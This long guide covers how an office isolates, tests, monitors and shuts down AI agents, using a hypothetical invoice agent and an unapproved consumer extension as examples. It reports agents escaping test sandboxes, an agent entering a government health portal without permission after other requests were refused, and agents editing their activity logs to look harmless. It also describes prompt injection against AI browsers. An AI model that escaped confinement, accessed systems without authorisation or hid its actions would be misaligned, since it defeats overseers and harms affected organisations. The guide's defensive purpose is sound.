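Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2 June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a kit that lets developers state what an agent may access. Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs. Microsoft planned two forms of MXC for the first release.

Process isolation is a process sandbox like those that come with many coding agents, except that Windows supplies it. The coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI has adopted it.

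Session isolation separates the agent further by giving it its own Windows account and a session apart from the employee's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. A misled agent can't type into the employee's windows or read what the employee has copied. Windows also records the agent's actions under the agent's account instead of the employee's.

Three management products are meant to apply these limits across an organisation. Entra supplies the agent's identity, Intune sends the rules to the laptop, and Agent 365 links a set of rules to a particular agent. For example, if IT registered an agent that sorts downloaded invoices and required it to run in an isolated session and open only the download folder, Windows would start the agent under its own account and deny it access to the shared drive.

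Much of this was unfinished in June. Microsoft describes Agent 365's integration with MXC in the present tense in one passage of its announcement, but writes in another that Agent 365's controls "will be used" to apply the limits.

| Component | Status on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Windows 365 for Agents (separate cloud desktops) | Generally available |
| Agent 365 discovery of agents on Windows | Starting with OpenClaw; GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code to follow |
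| MXC process isolation | Early preview due shortly afterwards |
| MXC session isolation | Early preview due shortly afterwards, without interactive desktops |
| MicroVMs and Linux containers under MXC | Planned |
| MXC inside Windows 365 for Agents | Planned |

IT should check the current status of each component before relying on it. The first version of session isolation lacks interactive desktops, so in the finance office it would suit an agent that works on files in the background, but probably not one that has to see and click through supplier portals on screen.

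MXC mainly helps with agents whose developers have adopted it. OpenClaw can now run on it, and NVIDIA is using it to bring OpenShell to Windows. Intune rules can require MXC isolation, but Microsoft doesn't explain what happens to agents that weren't built to support it. For an unknown agent, an application allowlist remains the more dependable control, because Windows blocks the program from starting whether or not its developer cooperates.

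### Macs and Chrome

On a Mac, a desktop agent that operates other applications generally needs the Accessibility permission to click and type, and the Screen Recording permission to see the display. IT can use device management to deny both to a named application. This stops the agent from controlling the desktop, but it doesn't affect browser extensions, which work inside web pages without either permission. It also doesn't stop a command-line agent from reading files that the user can open. For extensions and command-line agents, IT depends on an allowlist, often from a third-party security product, and on the agent's own Seatbelt sandbox and locked settings.

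With managed Chrome, IT can allow extensions by name, block any that request certain permissions, and keep an approved extension off chosen websites, such as the accounting system. It can also limit which Google accounts may sign in to the browser. The same policies work on Windows and Macs, but they don't control programs outside Chrome, including other browsers.

A mixed office therefore needs device management for desktop programs, browser policies for extensions, and an allowlist that includes only browsers IT manages. MXC adds a separate identity and session for local agents on Windows, but it doesn't replace any of these.

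### One unapproved invoice agent

Suppose a second clerk in the finance office gets tired of waiting for the approved agent. The office has no extension allowlist yet, so on Monday morning she is able to add a consumer agent's extension to Chrome. She signs in with a personal account, pays $20 for a month, and clicks "Allow" when the agent requests access to read her mailbox. By Thursday evening it has entered 240 invoices under her name.

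On Friday the weekly extension report shows a new extension that can read and change every website. IT finds no matching entry in the register. The list of account permissions shows a grant to the same supplier on Monday. The scan of installed programs finds nothing, and IT won't see the $20 charge because she paid it herself.

IT phones the employee before removing anything, because only she knows which supplier portals the agent used and whether she typed passwords into it. A technician records the browser extension's version and permissions and saves the relevant logs. IT then disables the extension, revokes its access to her mailbox, which would otherwise remain active, and signs her out of her work applications. She changes her portal passwords, because IT can't end sessions on the suppliers' websites.

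The agent ran with the clerk's full rights, so the office can't assume it only made entries. Someone compares all 240 entries with their PDFs, which takes two hours at 30 seconds each. Before the next payment run, the finance systems manager reviews every change to supplier records made under the clerk's name since Monday. The invoices contained bank details and went to an AI company under consumer terms, so privacy staff decide whether the office must notify anyone. The clerk has to delete the history herself because the account is personal.

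The clerk then asks whether she can keep the agent. IT refuses because the agent under review will do the same job with a draft-only account. If there were no equivalent, she could submit a request, but the office would need the business edition of the extension under its own contract, with separate accounts and a trial first. IT turns on the extension allowlist that afternoon. It also chases the supplier of the agent under review, whose answers account for ten days of her 19-day wait.

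## Testing the sandbox, monitoring agents and shutting them down

The invoice agent's approval record lists the right limits, but somebody may have mistyped a firewall rule or given the accounting login a permission it shouldn't have. IT therefore tests the limits before launch, records what the agent does while it runs, and prepares a way to stop it quickly.

### Acceptance tests before launch

The approval trial measured how well the agent enters invoices, while acceptance tests check its environment by attempting everything the agent should be unable to do.

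A technician signs in to the agent's virtual machine under the agent's account and runs a script that makes each attempt directly. Asking the agent to make the attempts would be a weaker test, because the model might decline, and a refusal would not show whether the sandbox would have blocked the attempt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

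Each attempt needs a control. Before trying to open the payroll spreadsheet from the virtual machine, the technician opens it from a staff laptop. Otherwise, a failure might only mean the shared drive was offline.

| Attempt from the agent's machine | Required result |
|---|---|
| Open the finance department's shared drive, by name and by numeric address | Both attempts fail |
| Open an unlisted website, another session's portal and a server on the office network | The proxy refuses and logs all three |
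| Connect to a website without the proxy, and look up an unlisted name | No connection and no answer |
| Open the current portal while the proxy is switched off | The attempt fails, because the machine has no other route |
| Use the accounting login to edit a dummy supplier record and release a small test payment | The accounting system refuses both |
| Search the machine's files, memory and settings for the real API key and the portal passwords | The search finds only the placeholder |
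| Change a stored log entry, then stop the program that sends new ones | The stored entry stays the same, and the gap sets off an alert |
| Leave behind a file, a cookie, a scheduled task and a changed instruction, then rebuild the machine | None of the four remains |
| Trigger the emergency stop while the agent is entering an invoice | Traffic ends within a minute, and the technician on call receives a message |

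The rebuild test should also cover data stored outside the machine, because some agents keep notes from earlier sessions on the supplier's computers. The technician can tell the agent that the test colour is purple, rebuild the machine, and ask for the colour in a new session. The technician can also copy a portal's cookie, let the agent sign out, and check that the copy no longer works.

A pass shows only that the routes the technician tried were closed. The agencies therefore also recommend regularly assessing an agent's ability to get past its safeguards. For the invoice agent, a security specialist could spend a day looking for routes the script doesn't cover.

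### When to repeat the tests

The NCSC advises organisations to validate their sandbox configurations regularly, according to Turner. Ghosh's 13 automated checks took less than half a minute, so IT could run a similar script after every rebuild and start the agent only if every check passed. Frequent checks also catch temporary changes that nobody reversed. If a technician opens the firewall for a repair and forgets to close it, a nightly test finds the gap within a day, but a test at each six-month renewal could leave it open for up to 26 weeks.

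Some tests, such as the dummy payment and the emergency stop, need a person. IT should repeat these at each renewal and after any change to the proxy rules, the accounts, the machine's template or the agent's version.

Isolation has failed even at AI developers with large security teams. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had left a test sandbox and breached a production environment at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An invoice agent is much less likely to try to escape, but its sandbox also depends on settings that people can get wrong.

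### The Medicare portal, a case of late discovery and late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered, without permission, a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. The agent viewed non-public aggregate statistics and parts of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records, and the government believes that it accessed no personal data.

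The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these messages. It was still 18 June in the United States when the access took place.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
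| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access while reviewing past runs | 53 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the email in their daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
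| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed for 53 days that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health portal. OpenAI found the access only through a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An office therefore can't count on the supplier of its agent to notice when the agent misuses a portal.

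OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet activity. He said that, as a result, it told the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that live alarms can remove most of the delay.

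After discovering the access, OpenAI took another 30 days to send a notice, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking is reasonable because a mistaken report wastes the recipient's time, but a first notice needs only the time of the access, the system affected, a person to call and a warning that details may change. The email went unread for almost 36 hours because it was sent to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. A phone call to a named person would have avoided this second delay.

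OpenAI apologised on 29 September and set up an Australian task force, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making it mandatory to report AI incidents within a fixed time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this does not yet create a duty to report.

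The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to mandate AI breach reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to give notice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until a law changes that, a customer who wants prompt notice from an agent's supplier should put a deadline in the contract.

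### What to record and where to keep it

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to analyse an agent's actions as they happen and afterwards. It lists agent transcripts, access logs, proxy activity and network traffic as sources for this analysis. IT needs four sets of records for the invoice agent because each is incomplete.

| Record | Contents | Where IT captures it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
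| Agent transcript | The clerk's request, page text, screenshots and the model's output | At the proxy, since every request to the model passes through it | Whether a tool did what the model requested |
| Tool calls | Each click, download and form entry, with its time and result | In the runtime on the agent's machine | Anything that an attacker in control of the machine hides |
| Proxy traffic | Each address, the amount of data sent, and whether the proxy allowed it | At the proxy | Activity inside the machine |
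| Sign-ins and account activity | Logins, new tokens, drafts and changes to permissions | In the accounting system, and in the portals that provide such records | Whether an entry matches its PDF |

Podala Narasimha recommends linking each request, model call, tool call and approval in a single trace. The finance office can do this with a job number. If the clerk finds a draft with the wrong bank account, IT looks up the job that created it and finds the PDF, the portal it came from and the model's output at that step. Without the number, IT has to match four sets of records by time, which is difficult if the systems' clocks differ.

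As in Airlock, the logs should go to a separate system, where neither the agent nor the staff who run it can change old entries. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs. In one scenario from their guidance, someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Agents may also hide evidence without being asked to. In AISI's July tests, agents edited earlier activity to make it look harmless after alarms were raised, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' usual safeguards, so an office agent is less likely to do this. Still, an agent's own account of its work shouldn't be the only one, and the agencies advise checking it against system logs.

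Poor records also make the damage harder to limit. In August 2026 Beacon, which sells customer software to charities, said it would probably not be able to identify exactly what data an intruder had accessed. It advised its customers to assume the intruder had downloaded everything. If the finance office didn't know which suppliers' details its agent had displayed, it might have to warn every supplier.

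### Signs that warrant a look

Alerts are useful only if most of the agent's normal work doesn't set them off. The flags in Ghosh's demonstration did not meet this condition. IT can use the trial to set better thresholds. The invoice agent normally needs about a dozen steps per invoice and 72 minutes per portal.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy refuses one unlisted address | A portal has moved its download page | Check the next morning |
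| After a refusal, the agent tries several other addresses or pages | A portal's links are broken | Stop automatically |
| The agent requests the supplier-records or payments page | The model has misread a menu | Stop automatically, since the job never needs these pages |
| The agent's account signs in from another machine or outside its schedule | A technician is running a test | Stop automatically |
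| One invoice takes more than 30 steps, or one portal more than two hours | The portal is slow or has a long list | End the session and check the next morning |
| The agent reports more invoices than there are drafts | A draft failed to save | Compare the lists before posting anything |
| Log entries stop while the machine is running | The network has a fault | Stop automatically |

The rule on repeated refusals reflects the Medicare case, in which the agent turned to Services Australia after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. A series of refusals can show that an agent is searching for another way in, even though each one might look like a success for the security controls.

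Automatic stops suit an agent that works overnight, when nobody is watching. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent handles only 60 invoices a night and most can wait until the next night. An agent that answers customers during the day would need a higher threshold for stopping.

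### The volume and privacy of full logs

A log of complete requests stores the same screenshots repeatedly, because the runtime sends the whole message list to the model at every pass. If each of the 12 passes adds one 300 KB screenshot, the log stores 78 screenshots per invoice instead of 12, or about 7 GB a week instead of 1.1 GB. The agencies note that agent logs are often repetitive and advise reducing their size without losing critical information. Here, IT can store each screenshot once and refer to it by number.

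Staff time is harder to save. Reading all 3,600 steps at 5 seconds each would take 5 hours a week, twice as long as the clerk spends checking drafts. A reviewer should read every transcript that triggered an alert and a random sample of perhaps five others a week. The sample might reveal a problem that no alert covers.

Full logs also create a privacy problem. The invoice agent's transcripts contain prices and bank details, and some suppliers are individuals trading under their own names. The logs could also be used to monitor the clerk, since they show when she checked each draft and how long she took. The office should tell her what it records and why, and shouldn't reuse the records to assess her performance without a separate decision.

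Several measures reduce the exposure:

- Recording pauses while a person signs in, so no password reaches the logs.
- Routine reports show only the last four digits of a bank account. IT can store a fingerprint of the full number for comparison, but should calculate it with a secret key. Otherwise, someone could recover an eight-digit number by trying all 100 million possibilities.
- Only the security team can open full transcripts, and the log server records each time somebody does.
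- IT deletes full transcripts sooner than the smaller records of addresses and sign-ins.

The office can use the Medicare dates to help set the retention period. The invoice agent's supplier deletes its data after 30 days, so if a problem were discovered after 53 days, the office could get nothing from the supplier. If the office kept its own full transcripts for 90 days, they would take up about 14 GB. The proxy and sign-in records are much smaller, and the office could keep them for a year.

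### Why ending the process is not enough

If the agent requests the supplier-records page at 1 a.m. and a technician closes its program, another program that the agent started may keep running, and a scheduled task may restart the agent for the next portal. If the supplier hosts the runtime, the desktop window is only a display, and the agent keeps running on the supplier's computers. Anyone who has copied the accounting token or a portal's cookie may still be able to use it from another computer. Closing the program also erases its memory, which may contain evidence.

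Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC says this may require controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and its model. A full shutdown has six steps:

1. Cut the network. IT does this at the proxy or firewall, where the agent can't reverse it. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so IT also has to close the open ones. The machine stays on, but data can no longer leave it.
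2. Cut the link to the model. IT disables the API key at the model provider and uses the supplier's control to stop all agents. The first step already blocks the invoice agent's model traffic. For an agent that the supplier hosts, this step is the one that stops it.
3. Revoke tokens and sessions. IT disables the agent's accounts but doesn't delete them, because deletion may remove their history. Some systems accept a token until it expires, even if the identity service has cancelled it, so the accounting system must block the account itself. Changing a portal password may not end an open session either, so the office may have to ask the supplier to do it.
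4. Preserve evidence. IT takes a snapshot of the machine, including its memory, copies the logs and asks the agent's supplier not to delete its records. The snapshot may contain credentials, which is one reason to revoke them beforehand.
5. Rebuild. IT starts from a template that predates the incident, issues new credentials and repeats the acceptance tests. If a new version of the agent caused the problem, IT returns to the previous one. The clerk also has to recheck the agent's drafts, which a rebuild leaves in place.
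6. Notify those affected. A second person should begin this as soon as the agent has stopped, without waiting for the rebuild. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an organisation normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

Speed matters most in the first three steps. The invoice agent takes a step about every 30 seconds, so if a technician needs an hour to respond, the agent can take another 120 steps, enough to process ten invoices.

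The agencies recommend testing response plans and teams regularly. IT should hold at least one rehearsal at night, because a daytime drill doesn't test whether anyone answers the phone overnight.

### The shutdown plan for the invoice agent

In its May guidance, the NCSC asked organisations to prepare for agent failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The hypothetical plan below uses the same first steps for all three, because a technician responding at 1 a.m. may not know which has happened.

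| When | Who | Action | Done when |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The proxy, the clerk, the technician on call or the head of accounts payable | Trigger the stop after any "stop automatically" sign, or a credible report from a supplier. Nobody needs permission | The technician on call has answered |
| Within 5 minutes | Technician | Block the agent's machine at the proxy and close open connections. Leave the machine on | The proxy log shows no traffic for one minute |
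| Within 10 minutes | Technician | Disable the model key and stop all agents in the supplier's console | A test request with the key fails |
| Within 15 minutes | Technician | Disable the agent's accounting identity, end its session on the current portal and change that portal's password | Test sign-ins fail |
| Within 1 hour | Technician | Take a snapshot with memory, copy the logs and ask the supplier to keep its records | A colleague can open the copies |
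| By noon on the next working day | Finance systems manager | Hold all the agent's drafts, review its earlier entries before the next payment run and change the other 24 portal passwords | The list of held drafts matches the accounting system's log |
| By noon on the next working day | Head of accounts payable and privacy officer | Phone the named contact at each affected supplier with a provisional notice. Decide whether to tell the regulator, within 72 hours of discovery | A person at each supplier has confirmed receipt |
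| Until the restart | Clerk | Enter invoices by hand, earliest due date first. A full 8-hour day covers 60 | No invoice is overdue |
| Before the restart | Security team | Find the cause, rebuild the machine, issue new credentials, run every acceptance test and process the 50 stored trial invoices | All tests pass and the invoice results are no worse than before |
| Restart | IT director and head of accounts payable | Review the approval and sign it again. Run the agent only in office hours for the first week | A week has passed without an alert |

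## Weighing managed deployment against unmanaged use

The finance office has given its agent a virtual machine, a proxy, a draft-only login, a clerk who checks every entry and a shutdown plan. A colleague installed a consumer agent for $20 and had it entering invoices the same day. The managed setup is worth the extra work only if it prevents enough harm and staff use the approved agent instead of their own.

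### Four policies

An organisation can block agents by preventing them from running and forbidding staff to use them. It can tolerate staff using consumer agents, which usually means nobody has made a decision and staff choose their own tools. It can let staff run agents themselves under written rules, for example only on public data. Or its IT department can provide a managed agent.

| | Block | Tolerate | Permit with rules | Provide a managed agent |
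|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Good on managed devices, none on personal ones | Depends on each employee's settings | Depends on whether staff follow the rules | Contract, narrow accounts and network limits |
| Accountability | Clear, since staff do the work themselves | The agent acts under the employee's name, without company logs | The employee answers for the result, with few records | A named owner, a separate account and logs |
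| Speed | Immediate | Immediate | Days, to write the rules | Weeks |
| Usefulness for the invoice job | None | High until something goes wrong | Low, because sensible rules would exclude bank details | High, though limited to drafts |
| Cost | 40 hours of a clerk's time a week, plus enforcement | About $20 a month, plus any incidents | Subscriptions and training | Set-up, licences and supervision |
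| Staff behaviour | Some will ignore the ban | Nobody needs to hide a tool, or check its work | People forget rules or stretch them | Some will still prefer their own tools |

An employer that tolerates staff use of consumer AI tools still has its legal duties. Mondaq's *Shadow AI*, a legal commentary, warns that staff who put personal data into an unapproved tool can breach the UK GDPR's requirements for lawfulness, fairness and transparency. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that UK ministers are preparing proposals that could require organisations to monitor agents' actions, notify others affected by an incident and preserve evidence. The proposals still need consultation and parliamentary approval. An organisation whose staff run agents from personal accounts would struggle to meet any of these requirements.

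Written rules cost little, but they work only if people remember them. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data leaks, commissioned a survey of 400 security managers in Britain and the United States in September 2026. More than a third said their organisation had written rules on what staff may not enter into AI tools but no technical measures to enforce them.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

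In December 2025 the research firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, which told security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future, according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Thurrott's *Gartner* explains that the firm defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarise the open page and an agent that can act on websites, including those where the user has signed in. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas have both features.

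Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* gives the analysts' reasons for recommending a pause. The browser's agent is open to prompt injection, and a phishing site can trick it into giving away a password. The model may reason badly and book the wrong flights. Company data may go to the supplier's cloud service. Staff may also tell the browser to complete their security training for them. Suppliers make these problems worse by choosing default settings that favour convenience.

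Gartner allowed limited trials. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Xu wrote that an organisation should first review the cloud service behind a browser and block the browser if the service isn't secure enough. If it is, Xu would let knowledgeable staff try the browser on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications. They should switch off data retention, delete stored histories regularly and watch what the agent does. Xu prefers suppliers that already hold the organisation's data, such as Microsoft for a company that uses Microsoft 365. These conditions exclude the invoice job, which involves bank details and the accounting system.

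Some practitioners doubt that customers can carry out the review. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security company, told TechNewsWorld that suppliers won't let customers audit a model's internal workings. That is true, but an office doesn't need to inspect the model to learn how long a supplier keeps its screenshots. Akhil Verghese, who runs the AI consultancy Krazimo, raised the more practical problem that the terms may change after the review.

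The main criticism of Gartner, made in Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban*, is that it blamed browsers for risks that all come from AI agents and their links to cloud services, whether or not the agents run in a browser. An employee who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot in another tab leaks it just as a browser's AI sidebar does. Suppliers are also adding agents to Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom, which few companies could ban. The article is an opinion piece that ends by recommending security products.

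Blocking can still help, though the critics are right about where the risk comes from. An agent in an employee's browser can use every site where she is signed in, while a chatbot in a separate tab receives only what she pastes, so blocking the agent removes a large part of her exposure. Thurrott notes that Gartner's definition already covers Microsoft Edge. Companies can't ban Microsoft, but they can often turn off a particular Microsoft feature, so an IT department that takes the advice seriously would disable the agent in Edge and keep the browser.

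Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn the advice. *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), a Japanese translation of Xu's article, repeated it unchanged on 20 February. But the firm's later work is closer to its critics. A press release from LayerX Security (2026), which sells controls for AI browsers, quotes a newer report by Watts that describes modern browsers as "agentic AI applications which happen to use web protocols". According to InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), Gartner warned in May that blocking or tightly restricting agents was not a long-term solution, because staff without approved tools would probably turn to unapproved ones, and recommended clear rules on who may create and share agents and which connections they may use. The two positions are compatible if the December advice was a temporary measure for one immature kind of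 product, as "for now" suggests.

### The NCSC's case for reducing shadow AI

The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) blog post of 7 September 2026 concentrates on why staff use AI without the IT department's approval. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that approved tools often don't meet their needs, or that policies are unclear or too restrictive. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC as expecting staff to keep adopting services before their employers can assess them, and to do so more as AI becomes cheaper.

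That expectation explains why the NCSC aims only to reduce shadow AI. A department that assumes its ban on agents has worked will stop looking for them, and will miss the chance to find out what people use them for and offer a safer way to do the same work. The NCSC still isn't recommending tolerance. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the agency's David Chismon as calling for "clear guardrails" on secure use, and the agency asks individuals to consider which service they are using before they share work data.

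The NCSC's statement is a judgement based on experience with unapproved software in general, and the NCSC reports no test of the approach. Partial blocking can still help, even though no organisation can block every AI tool. An extension allowlist would have stopped the second clerk on Monday morning, but not a colleague who ran an agent at home. Gartner's and the NCSC's positions conflict only if an organisation relies on blocking alone.

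### Consumer and business terms for the same product

Staff may use the wrong edition of a product their company has approved. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports another BlackFog survey, of 2,000 people, in which about 34% said they used free versions of tools that their company had approved. Those staff may believe they are following the rules, but the supplier's consumer terms govern the data they enter.

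| Term | Typical consumer account | Typical business account |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The supplier's default, which the employee may be able to shorten | The contract sets a period, and an administrator can sometimes shorten it |
| Training on data | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Usually excluded by contract |
| Logs | A history in the employee's own account, which the employer can't open | Administrators can usually see or export some records, depending on the plan |
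| Administrator control | None | Users, websites, add-ons and sometimes approval settings |

Google treats consumer and business data differently. According to Google documentation cited in TechTarget's *Evaluating browser security in the AI search era*, the company uses consumer search activity to improve its services, including by training AI models, unless users opt out. Google says it doesn't train its models on the prompts of business customers on Workspace, as Punto Informatico's *Google trasforma Chrome in un collega di lavoro AI, ecco come* reports. Chrome's business agent, which Google first offered to Workspace users in the United States, asks the user to confirm before the final action. Google also lets IT departments detect unapproved AI services and extensions. Punto Informatico points out that this helps Google too, since departments can use it to block competing agents.

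Anthropic also treats consumer and business accounts differently. In August 2025 it began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused. The change did not apply to its business plans. A clerk who accepted on a personal account would have let Anthropic keep any suppliers' bank details she entered for years, without her employer knowing.

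Better terms don't make the agent itself safer, because the business edition may run the same model. They also don't stop staff from sharing too much. LBC reports that nearly half of the security managers in BlackFog's September survey said their organisation had exposed sensitive information through AI, and 77% of those managers said a company-approved tool was involved.

The 77% doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous, because if most AI use at work goes through them, most incidents will involve them even if each use is safer. The survey also doesn't specify when the incidents happened or whether the information became public, and it may count free versions of approved products. The survey does suggest that approving tools by name isn't enough. Only 48% of the managers could produce a record of the types of data that had left through AI tools.

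### Whether bans work and approved tools replace unapproved ones

Much of the evidence on bans comes from asking people what they do or would do. The software company Software AG found that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*. People don't always act as they predict, and the figure doesn't show whether the other 54% would stop. If they did, a ban would roughly halve the number of users, a substantial effect for a policy that critics call useless.

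In TechRadar's *Tackling Shadow AI*, an executive at the software company Box writes, without giving a source, that 40% of workers worldwide use tools their organisation has banned. In BlackFog's September survey, 54% of managers said they could block or restrict unapproved tools, and 32% said they could spot them but not consistently stop them. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Help Net Security that they had uploaded company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and that "blocking access doesn't work". This is one person's experience, but it shows that some staff knowingly break the rules.

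The data security company Cyberhaven reported in October 2025, the month Atlas came out, that 27.7% of organisations already had at least one user with the browser installed, according to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*. In some companies, up to 10% of employees were actively using it. The figures show that staff can adopt a new agent faster than any department could review it. They don't show how many of those organisations had banned Atlas, so they can't be used to judge whether bans work.

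The claim that approved tools displace unapproved ones has even less support. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) predicts that organisations with simple approved tools will have more control and fewer incidents than those with strict bans, but this is a consultancy's opinion. The 34% who used free versions of approved tools suggest that approving a product isn't enough if the company's edition is harder to reach. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that approved tools often don't meet employees' needs. It cites a survey of more than 1,000 US employees by Cybernews, a news site, in which 59% of respondents, and 93% of executives and senior managers, used unapproved AI tools. If managers can already choose the company's tools and still use others, a better selection may not change their behaviour.

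An organisation can introduce the managed agent in one department two months before another to test whether it reduces unapproved use. Suppose IT's scans find 20 unapproved agents in each department at the start and, two months later, 8 in the department with the managed agent and 17 in the other. The number fell by 12 with the managed agent and by 3 without it, so the managed agent probably accounts for about nine of the 12. Scans would miss agents on personal devices, and two departments are a small sample, but the result would still be better evidence than a survey of intentions.

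### What a six-week wait costs

An office can work out how large the cost of ignoring shadow AI would have to be to justify waiting for approval, even though DNV calls that cost incalculable.

Entering 300 invoices a week by hand takes a clerk 40 hours. With the agent, the clerk spends 2.5 hours checking drafts. If the agent fails to finish 15 invoices (5%) and the clerk enters those by hand in 2 hours, the agent saves 35.5 hours a week.

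If approval takes six weeks, close to the 40-day average that Vertice reported for new software purchases, the office loses 213 hours. At $25 an hour, the wait costs $5,325.

The clerk could avoid that cost by using a consumer agent in the meantime. Suppose the only danger is a single $100,000 loss, for example from payments to a fraudster's account. Early use saves $5,325, so it breaks even if it raises the chance of that loss by 5.3 percentage points. Only the increase counts, because a clerk working by hand can also fall for a fraud.

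| Assumption changed | Cost of waiting | Break-even chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,325 | 5.3% |
| Approval takes 19 working days, as in the approval record | $3,373 | 3.4% |
| Approval takes 12 weeks | $10,650 | 10.7% |
| The clerk's time costs $40 an hour | $8,520 | 8.5% |
| The agent fails on 90 invoices a week instead of 15 | $3,825 | 3.8% |
| The loss would be $20,000 | $5,325 | 26.6% |
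| The loss would be $670,000 | $5,325 | 0.8% |

The size of the loss matters most. The $670,000 in the last row comes from research by Netwrix, a security company, cited by TechRadar. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI that much more, on average, than organisations with less. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because the first group may also have weak security in general. The figure is also an average for organisations that suffered a breach, and is probably too high for one finance office.

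The 5% failure rate is a guess. The trial used past invoices, whereas live portals go down and change their layouts. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) also reported in September that agents were still not very good at browsing on their own. But even if the agent failed on 30% of invoices, it would still save 25.5 hours a week.

A 5.3% chance in six weeks is high, because at the same rate the office would have about a 38% chance of such a loss over a year. Nobody has measured the real six-week chance, but if it were 1%, the expected loss would be $1,000 and early use would have a net benefit of $4,325. On this calculation alone, the second clerk's impatience was reasonable.

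### What the sum omits

The biggest omission is that unmanaged use rarely continues for six weeks without interruption. IT found the second clerk's extension on Friday, after it had entered 240 invoices. At the same rates, and after subtracting the two hours someone spent comparing the entries with their PDFs, the agent saved 28.4 hours, worth $710. If IT, privacy staff and the finance systems manager spent ten hours on the investigation at $60 an hour, $110 of that saving is left. Early use would then come out ahead only if it added less than about a 0.1% chance of the $100,000 loss.

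The calculation also depends on the clerk checking every entry, but an unmanaged agent has no checkpoint requiring this. If she skips the checks, she saves 38 hours a week, worth $5,700 over six weeks. At the trial's error rate, 18 wrong entries would reach the ledger in that time. If correcting them cost more than about $317 each on average, the whole saving would be lost, even without fraud or a data breach.

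Early use may harm people who don't benefit from it. If bank details leak, suppliers may face fraud attempts even if the office loses nothing. Raconteur reports that just over 20% of the people who used unapproved tools in Okta's survey had shared login credentials with them, and those passwords may open systems that belong to someone else, such as a supplier's portal. Data protection law also applies whether or not anyone loses money, so an employer can't justify a breach by showing that the expected gain was larger.

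The calculation leaves out some factors that would strengthen the case for early use. The clerk's time may be worth more to the office than her wage if late invoices lead to penalties. The calculation also omits the losses that managed agents can still cause after approval. On the other hand, the freed hours are worth $25 each only if she has other useful work to do.

Besides waiting or using the agent unmanaged, the office can shorten the review, and each week saved is worth $887.50. The supplier's answers took 10 of the 19 working days. If the IT department had collected them before anyone needed the product, it would have saved about $1,775 on this request, and more whenever another office asked for the same agent.

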